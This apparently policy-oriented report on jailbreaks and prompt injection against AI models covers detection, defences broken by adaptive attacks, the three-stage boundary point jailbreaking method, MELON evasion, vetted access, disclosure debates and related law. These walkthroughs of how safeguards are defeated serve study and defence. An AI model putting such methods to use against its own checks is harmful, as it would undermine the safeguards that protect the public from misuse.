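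Stateful detection also requires the service to store requests and identify which belong together. OpenAI's monitor for agents acting outside their instructions can't connect some API requests because they carry no lasting conversation identifier. A detector of repeated attacks would have the same difficulty with those requests.

### Watching accounts

An attacker who spreads a search over many accounts has to create, buy or steal them, and this can leave traces. The accounts may share a device, payment card or phone number, or someone may have opened dozens within a few minutes. Requests made with a stolen API key may suddenly become far more frequent, come from another country and cover new subjects. A reseller's account may carry the traffic of hundreds of unrelated people.

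None of these signs proves an attack. A university can put thousands of students behind one internet address, and a company can pay for all its employees with one card. The signs are more useful when combined with each other or with alarms from the classifiers.

OpenAI may send an account that triggers enough alarms about biology or hacking to a deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer. The company can then add monitoring, restrict the account, or close it. A business can attach an identifier for each user of its application, which lets OpenAI act against one user instead of the whole application. OpenAI describes this process without giving error rates, so it is hard to judge how many attackers the process catches or how many innocent users it affects.

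OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses more hacking requests from accounts the company considers higher-risk, and that it monitors more of those accounts' activity. This milder response suits uncertain evidence better than a ban does, because an innocent user placed in the stricter group loses some help but keeps the account.

Investigators can also find attacks that no single alarm reveals. OpenAI considers a user who splits a harmful project into permissible steps across several sessions, accounts and products. A person reviewing the linked accounts might recognise the project, even if each step looked acceptable. OpenAI also uses conversations from its investigations team to test its monitors, so finding one attack can help catch later ones. But investigations usually happen after the attack, when the attacker may already have the answer.

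### Marks that tools leave

Many red-teaming tools send published prompts, so a provider can store the ones that come with garak or JailbreakBench and check incoming messages against them. Default settings, such as garak's five replies to each prompt, also leave recognizable patterns. A tool may also send its tests in a fixed order or put its own name in the header of each request.

These fingerprints catch only careless users, because the tools are open source and anyone can change the header or the order. PyRIT's converters can also translate or reword every prompt before it is sent. Attacks written by PAIR or a trained attacker model contain no fixed text to look for.

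A match also identifies the tool but not the user's purpose. Someone running garak with its default settings may well be a developer testing a product. Providers also have an incentive to block the published prompts, which would improve a model's garak score without making it any safer against new ones.

### Twelve defences, attacked one at a time

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero when first reported. They attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to break it. The table shows the share of test cases in which these new attacks succeeded.

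| Kind of defence | Name | Protects against | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting | Prompt injection | over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | over 95% |
| | RPO | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| | StruQ | Prompt injection | 100% |
| | Meta SecAlign | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Prompt injection | over 90% each |
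| | PIGuard | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Hidden tests | Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | all |
| | MELON | Prompt injection | 76–95% |

Spotlighting marks the text a model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside text. Stored attacks succeeded against these defenses in as few as 1 percent of cases.

MELON runs an AI agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from the outside text. When the attacker didn't know about MELON, a search for attacks still succeeded in 76 percent of cases. When the attacker knew the method, the search found instructions that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

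Many of the injections that got past filters read like routine workplace instructions, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also block many real instructions. In the contest with more than 500 participants, people produced 123 successful injections even against the strictest filter setting. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

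The test arguably favoured the attacker. It assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power and targeted each defence separately. The search also received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a commercial service has no reason to reveal.

In reply to the first objection, Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how many resources it takes to break them. They don't consider a defence secure if it falls to a day's work on a cluster of graphics processors. The contest partly answers the other objections, since its participants had only limited feedback and still broke every system in the selected set. But 500 people worked on the same targets, which is far more effort than most attackers can muster.

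The researchers also say that combining several filters didn't stop their attacks. This is less discouraging than it sounds, because three of the four filters were small classifiers of the same basic type, trained on similar collections of known attacks, and probably shared many weaknesses.

### What layers add

If three checks each stop 90 percent of attacks and their failures are unrelated, only 0.1 percent get past all three. If they all fail on the same attacks, 10 percent get through and the second and third checks add nothing. OpenAI therefore trains its models' refusals of biology requests separately from its classifiers, so that one trick is less likely to defeat both.

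A test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much difference the outer layers can make. OpenAI took the best universal jailbreak from its automated search and used it on a set of hacking tasks. The jailbroken model completed 83 percent of the tasks with blocking switched off, 10 percent with an early version of the safeguards on, and none after further repairs. OpenAI had made those repairs in response to this jailbreak, so the final result is weak evidence of how well the safeguards stop others.

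Layered safeguards also make an attacker's search for a jailbreak easier to detect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, spent the summer of 2025 attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) says that AISI's testers could still find universal jailbreaks near the end of the testing, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many alarms. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the test, and a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

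Detecting repeated attack attempts and closing the account behind them is the best answer to the objection that adaptive attacks always win, because attackers need repeated attempts to adapt. It depends on accounts being hard to replace, and the trade in stolen keys and resold access makes replacing them easier. It also works only if attackers run their search on the provider's system and not on a surrogate model.

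### How long leading models hold out

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that finding jailbreaks is getting harder in some areas. For two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose by a factor of 40. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies describes an increase from 10 minutes to seven hours, which is probably the same comparison.

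Davies attributes such gains to engineering effort rather than better models. A model's general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. Protection also varied by type of misuse, with safeguards taking about five hours to bypass for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content.

Results from 2026 come from the developers themselves and from news reports by The Decoder and SC Media.

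| Model | Testers | Reported effort | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the new classifiers | Paid testers | 1,736 hours | No universal jailbreak, one serious one | Cunningham and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak for hacking | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | Public bounty | About 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two for single tasks | SC Media |
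| GPT-5.6 | AISI | Often a few hours | Universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private teams | Not given | None that met the severity criteria | OpenAI |

The table can't show which company's safeguards are better, because the tests differed. Unlike ordinary attackers, AISI's testers could read the GPT-5.6 monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules, and could see its verdicts as they worked. The Sonnet test concerned weapons, while AISI's tests of the GPT models concerned hacking, where harmless and harmful requests are harder to tell apart. A specialist also gets more done in an hour than an average bounty hunter.

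AISI's results are still a warning. Its jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 worked on long hacking tasks and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks it received, but AISI expected more testing to find similar ones. After the GPT-5.5 test, AISI couldn't confirm how well OpenAI's final fix worked.

GPT-6 Astra appears to resist jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its training included attacks from models such as GPT-Red, and it refused 91.5 percent of a set of hacking jailbreaks without help from the outer safeguards, compared with 59 percent for Sol. The private teams could see which layer had blocked each attempt, so their failure to find a serious jailbreak is stronger evidence than an ordinary user's would be. But OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company then addressed them. One measured part of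 that search used about 200,000 GPU hours, which is more computing than most criminals could obtain.

Anthropic also tested Fable 5 with an automated attacker that could take 400 turns and backtrack whenever the model blocked it. SC Media reports that the attacker's success rate was 5.4 percent, compared with 56.6 percent against Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successes on more realistic ones.

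An outside test covered more subjects. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used the HackAgent attack framework to try 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories on the same two models. A panel of three judge models rechecked every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, but the remaining weaknesses were larger than the overall averages suggested. This fits Davies's finding that protection varies greatly by subject, since developers concentrate their strongest classifiers on a few dangerous subjects.

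People also disagree about what counts as breaking a model. SecurityWeek reported that a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have extracted useful information on explosives and hacking from Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the posts didn't show a jailbreak of its core safeguards.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale, from 0 to 4, for jailbreaks used for hacking. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can already do, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak scores 0 if it adds nothing to what existing tools can do. Anthropic says weaker models could find the same flaws that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find, so that case would probably score low.

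The scale could make time-to-break figures easier to compare, because testers could report the hours needed to reach a given level. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 already says that the company found no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak, the top level. This doesn't rule out less serious ones, and Anthropic is judging a model it sells.

### Models that run in private

All these checks depend on the attacker using a model that somebody else runs, so they can't detect attacks made with an abliterated model on a home computer. Even with their refusals in place, open-weight models are about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, according to Davies. A company that hosts open-weight models for customers can still monitor their use, but customers who object can download the same model and run it themselves.

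Attackers can also hide their search for an attack on a hosted model by running it on a private surrogate, so the classifiers that check single exchanges have to catch the finished attempt. When the whole attack runs in private, the first thing anyone else can detect is its result, such as a phishing email or a break-in. Spam filters and network monitors can catch those whether or not an AI model was involved.

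## Restricting access to tools and models

A provider can't see what people do on their own computers, so some restrictions limit who can get a powerful model or an attack tool. Model providers choose their customers, websites choose which files to host, and attack-tool developers choose what to release. The law can punish some of what these restrictions don't prevent.

### What a model provider can hold back

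A provider can close the account of any customer who breaks its rules. Banned users can return with stolen or resold API keys, so providers also try to make their services less useful for finding attacks.

One way is to return only the finished text, without the probabilities that would show an attacker how close a failed attempt came. In February 2026, AISI developed a way around this, called boundary point jailbreaking. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, describes three stages:

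1. The program starts with a large batch of harmful prompts, all of which the model refuses. It distorts their text at random until some get through.
2. The share that gets through serves as a score. The program tries different attack texts in front of the prompts and keeps those that raise the score.
3. It reduces the distortion round by round, until the prompts read normally and the attack text alone gets them through.

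Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 distorted prompts that use one attack text and 45 of 100 that use another. The attacker can tell from the answers and refusals alone that the second text works better. However, the method produces a large number of refusals, which a provider can notice if it compares requests with one another.

Limiting how fast customers can send requests doesn't help much. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, a reference page for its specialised hacking models, lists limits from 500 requests a minute for the smallest customers to 15,000 for the largest. OpenAI sets these limits to share out its capacity, not to stop attacks. A search with 256,000 queries, as many as GCG uses, would take about eight and a half hours at the lower limit and 17 minutes at the higher one.

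The same page lists fine-tuning as unsupported. This restriction matters more because a customer who could fine-tune a hosted model might train away its refusals, as people do with open-weight models.

Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5 include keeping customers' data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company needs the data to investigate jailbreaks, and admits that customers dislike the policy. When a classifier blocks a hacking request to Fable 5, the service notifies the user and passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. This way, a user with a legitimate question may still get an answer without the stronger model helping attackers.

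### Vetted access for security work

Blocking hacking requests also blocks people whose job is to test security. Anthropic sorts such requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Writing ransomware is prohibited. Penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems, is "high-risk dual use", and so is writing exploits. Anthropic aims to block this category on Fable 5 too, until it can better limit access to people it trusts. A few organisations can instead use Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

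OpenAI has a larger scheme called Daybreak. CyberScoop described three levels of access at its launch, with the strictest identity checks for the most permissive model. OpenAI reorganised the scheme in August 2026, when, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders were running into high refusal rates on leading models. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, such as finding flaws and analysing malware. Daybreak Red is for advanced research, including confirming that an exploit works. OpenAI lists what each tier unlocks:

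| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Sol and Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

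A Blue member who switches from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol therefore faces the ordinary refusals again. OpenAI requires more vetting for stronger models, which is a sensible precaution but leaves most approved defenders a version behind. Even on the older models, approval doesn't remove every refusal. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol can still refuse some requests made through Blue, presumably because OpenAI has removed the outer filters but not the refusals trained into the model.

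Smaller companies can benefit from restricted models without being vetted themselves. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes partners, including Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, that use the models on their customers' behalf. Only the partners have access to the models. OpenAI says the safeguards depend on the work and can include identity checks, an agreed scope for each test, logs and human oversight.

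This leaves OpenAI with fewer accounts to watch, but each one is a more valuable target for attackers. Someone who steals an ordinary key still has to get past the model's refusals, many of which are already switched off for a Daybreak key. Vetting confirms a customer's identity but can't show what they will do later, so the logs matter as much as the identity check.

### What code and model hosts remove

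GitHub's rules explicitly allow dual-use security tools and research on exploits, but forbid using the site to support an attack directly, for example by delivering malware from it. GitHub rewrote the rules in 2021, after it took down a researcher's exploit for Microsoft's email server software and other researchers objected. It kept the right to restrict dual-use code during a widespread attack that relies on the site. Attack libraries, red-teaming frameworks and refusal-removal programs fit within these rules.

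Some projects that seem to break platform rules stay up. 10a Labs found nine dedicated malware generators among the GitHub applications it identified. One user maintained a malware generator and a "master hacker" chatbot with 201 stars, both built on the same uncensored model. This suggests light enforcement, but a search of current projects can't show how many GitHub has already removed.

Hugging Face hosts thousands of uncensored models and doesn't exclude them as a class, but it has acted against individual ones. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a chatbot trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board. One of the three largest copying accounts, described earlier, also disappeared, but 10a Labs doesn't give a reason, so this may not have been enforcement.

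Closing the other large accounts would have side effects. One belongs to a student who had posted 364 compressed copies of uncensored models among more than 26,000 models. Closing that account would remove about 70 ordinary models for every uncensored one, so Hugging Face would do better to remove only the uncensored copies. The largest account takes requests from the public and has had about 3,000 discussions with users. If Hugging Face deleted a popular copy but left the original, someone could ask this account for another.

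Companies can also offer uncensored models without relying on hosts such as Hugging Face. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model and offers uncensored models, including one made with Heretic, through its own service. Other people have put 73 copies of the commissioned model on Hugging Face, but Venice could keep selling access if every copy were removed.

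### Releasing, delaying or withholding a tool

Developers have the most control over an attack tool before they release it. Most of the tools in the earlier sections were released in full, with code that anyone can run.

Delayed release gives developers time to respond. 0DIN, which pays people for reporting jailbreaks, received a report of one on 19 August 2025 that worked on three Claude models. 0DIN (2026) published it almost a year later, on 11 August 2026. By then Anthropic had released several newer models, so the details were less useful to an attacker. 0DIN also turns reports into test prompts for its commercial scanner, which has more than 400, so its customers can check their own systems for weaknesses found elsewhere.

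OpenAI is keeping GPT-Red, the model it trained to attack its other models, internal and will not release it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The company says it deliberately trained the model to be good at malicious tasks and wants to keep those abilities away from attackers. People who use GPT-5.6 still benefit because OpenAI trained that model on GPT-Red's attacks, but other developers can't run GPT-Red against their own models. Withholding it also protects the public only until somebody else trains a similar attacker. The published description of the training makes that easier, though the computing power required is still a serious barrier.

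### The case for publishing attack code

A defence that only its inventors have attacked may be much weaker than it looks. Nasr and colleagues broke defences whose original tests had found almost no successful attacks. Pintor and colleagues found the same error in four attack libraries, which they could do because the code was public. If each company kept its attack code private, a similar error could go unnoticed for years, and customers would have to trust the company's claim that a product was safe.

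Publication also lets people compare models over time. 0DIN ran its catalogue of known jailbreaks against three successive Claude models and found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before the test finished. The results show that old attacks have mostly stopped working, though they can't show how a model would handle new ones. Nobody could have measured this change without a shared record of the old attacks.

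Supporters also point to ordinary software, where researchers have long published flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. Anthropic, whose own models are targets for jailbreaks, endorses this practice for software flaws because it holds that defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the report. Attackers seem to get little from the more academic tools. If criminals have barely used gradient searches in the years since the code became public, hiding the next such tool would hinder researchers far more than criminals.

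### The case against publishing it

The comparison with software fails when a flaw cannot be repaired. A company can fix a flaw in a program and send the fix to every user, but nobody can do this for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. An improved refusal-removal tool therefore helps attackers permanently, while defenders only learn of the threat. Even for hosted models, Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Some researchers dispute this because a few examples can be enough to block a class of jailbreaks, though blocking one class does not solve the whole problem.

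Published code also lets less skilled people use a technique. After Heretic reduced refusal removal to one command, the number of people making uncensored models grew quickly. The tools criminals have used so far offer little reassurance, because coding agents can now supply the expertise that academic code used to require. The *Claudini* experiments showed that a library of working attacks gives those agents a much better starting point.

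Anthropic's draft severity scale for hacking jailbreaks has four measures, one of which is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score on this measure, so publishing a previously private jailbreak raises its score.

The strength of each side's argument depends on the kind of tool. The case for publishing is strong for libraries that attack image classifiers, because their benefits to testing are well documented and evidence of criminal use is lacking. It is weakest for tools that strip refusals from open-weight models, because defenders can do so little with the information. Jailbreaks for hosted models fall in between, and the timing and amount of detail matter most for them. CNAS distinguishes between openly publishing a technique and openly publishing a finished prompt. Other researchers can check and extend the work from a description of the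 technique, while a finished prompt can be used without understanding it. Coding agents narrow this gap because they can turn a description into working code.

### Where to report a jailbreak

Delayed publication works only if the researcher has somewhere to report the finding first. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher has to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept the company's judgement of how serious the finding is, without seeing the grading criteria. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Neither agreement clearly allows the researcher to warn another company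 whose models have the same weakness.

Anthropic's newer programme for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, but the programme doesn't pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference comes from outside pressure rather than the size of the danger, because Anthropic set up the programme after the US government had forced it to withdraw the model.

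Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which let users flag a bad answer but not explain the method that produced it. SpaceXAI provides an email address for reports. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

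The two writers have a stake in this. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments, and a bigger role for outside testers could bring it more work. But the companies publish the terms the two object to, so readers can check them.

They propose an independent clearinghouse that would take reports, grade them by one standard and notify every affected developer at once. Developers would get a limited time to fix the problem before the finder could publish. The CERT Coordination Center in the US has done this for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the same process, although developers can still ignore the reports. A clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for many models in one place, which would make it an attractive target for thieves.

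People outside these programmes decide for themselves what to share. In July 2026, the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it. Withholding it kept the prompt away from criminals but also prevented others from checking the claim.

### Paying people to attack

Contests let people attack models legally and give them a reason to report what they find. Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, opened its largest contest in October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI for prompt injections against AI agents. Google DeepMind and Meta were therefore paying for attacks in a contest while their own reporting programmes excluded jailbreaks. Prompt injections aren't the same as jailbreaks, but the companies clearly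 see some value in outside attackers.

Entrants in the contest attack agents inside simulated environments. Gray Swan and other testers try to break out of these environments first. The public contest uses models with their safeguards on. Gray Swan also runs private contests, sometimes with the safeguards off, for vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements. A person has to operate each AI agent being tested, and Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent that misbehaves.

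Finding enough testers is getting harder. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said the best performer on its original platform, which opened in 2024, was a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for tricking chatbots. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. Gray Swan now offers beginners' exercises and certificates. These teach people to attack AI systems, a risk the company presumably accepts because developers need testers.

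### Laws on hacking tools

Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act covers making, supplying and obtaining hacking tools. It is an offence to make or supply a tool intending someone to use it for a hacking offence, or to supply one believing it is likely to be used that way. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. A "tool" can be a program or data, so a text file could count.

The word "likely" worries people who publish dual-use software, because anyone who writes a popular attack tool can guess that some users will be criminals. Official guidance reduces the risk by directing prosecutors to consider whether the maker developed the tool mainly for crime, whether it is widely available through legitimate channels, and whether people generally use it lawfully. Garak and PyRIT look safe by those tests, unlike a service that advertises phishing kits on a crime forum.

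It is much less clear that the law covers jailbreaks. The offences behind section 3A involve getting into a computer without permission or interfering with how it works. A paying customer who jailbreaks a chatbot has permission to use the service, though not in that way. Someone who removes the refusals from a model on a home computer hasn't entered anyone else's system. A program that collects stolen API keys fits section 3A far better.

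Honest testers have only partial protection. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it may not cover getting a chatbot to write something forbidden, because it concerns security flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that trying to produce harmful output breaks the developers' usage policies. Companies that promise not to pursue people who report security flaws often exclude jailbreaks.

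Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, resistant to outsiders' attempts to manipulate them, and it names adversarial examples as one such threat. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 at the latest. A separate article requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing. European developers therefore need attack tools to comply with the law, which is a practical argument against banning the tools outright.

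### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft has used a civil lawsuit to disrupt a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's complaint, filed in a US federal court in Virginia in December 2024, the group collected customers' exposed login details and used them to reach the company's hosted version of OpenAI's models. The group then got around the safeguards and resold access, with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

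The court let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the operation. Such a seizure is quicker than a criminal prosecution and works even if the defendants never come to court. But this case involved stolen credentials, so it only weakly supports the idea that a company could sue someone for jailbreaking a model through their own account. It would not help against a seller who runs an uncensored model on private machines.

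### The order against Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government restricted a model because of a jailbreak. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CNAS describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained the new classifier described earlier.

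Accounts differ on what caused the order. 0DIN blames a widely shared jailbreak by Pliny the Liberator. Anthropic traces it to the report by Amazon's researchers. Anthropic is better placed to know, since it worked through that report with the government. CNAS adds that several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model, and that the government acted when Anthropic didn't fix the problem immediately.

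People also disagree about whether the jailbreak was serious. The administration called its source a highly credible partner. Anthropic tried the report's one demonstration of an exploit on eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the exploit. In an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes, the security expert Katie Moussouris says the report showed experts asking Fable to help find and repair bugs, which she called "the model working as intended". Moussouris saw the report through Anthropic but says she wasn't paid.

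If that is right, the order did little to limit what attackers could do, because they could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic's severity scale accounts for this by comparing each jailbreak with the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

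CNAS wants the government to set up a permanent process that would reproduce a reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and grade it before deciding how to respond. The response could range from a simple patch to identity checks or a shutdown. Such a process would probably have revealed within days that other models could do the same thing. It would need to be fast, because attackers could use a jailbreak that did unlock new abilities while officials were still testing it.

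### Proposals in 2026

Several American proposals followed that summer and autumn, mostly aimed at the companies that make AI models.

| Proposal | Reported | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| House "kill switch" bill | July | Let the government shut down or restrict risky models |
| Florida attorney general's plan | September | Criminal penalties for companies whose AI products people use to commit crimes |
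| Draft Senate bill | September | Impose a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws |
| Bipartisan push by senators | October | Civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models over misuse |

None of the reports describes a ban on jailbreak tools (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*; FOX 35 Orlando, 2026, *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies*; Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*; Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). The senators' proposal comes closest because it would also cover people who misuse a model, but someone who only publishes attack code did not make the model and may not use it.

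A government can block a model most effectively before its release. After release, it can order a company to switch off a hosted model, as happened with Fable 5, but an order against an open-weight model can only stop new official downloads.

Liability would give companies a reason to invest in safeguards, but it might also discourage them from investigating their models' risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer may avoid recording these risks because the records could help someone prove negligence. A company that fears a lawsuit could also decide it is safer not to answer a jailbreak report. A law could counter this by protecting companies that fix reported problems promptly, or by requiring companies to accept reports.
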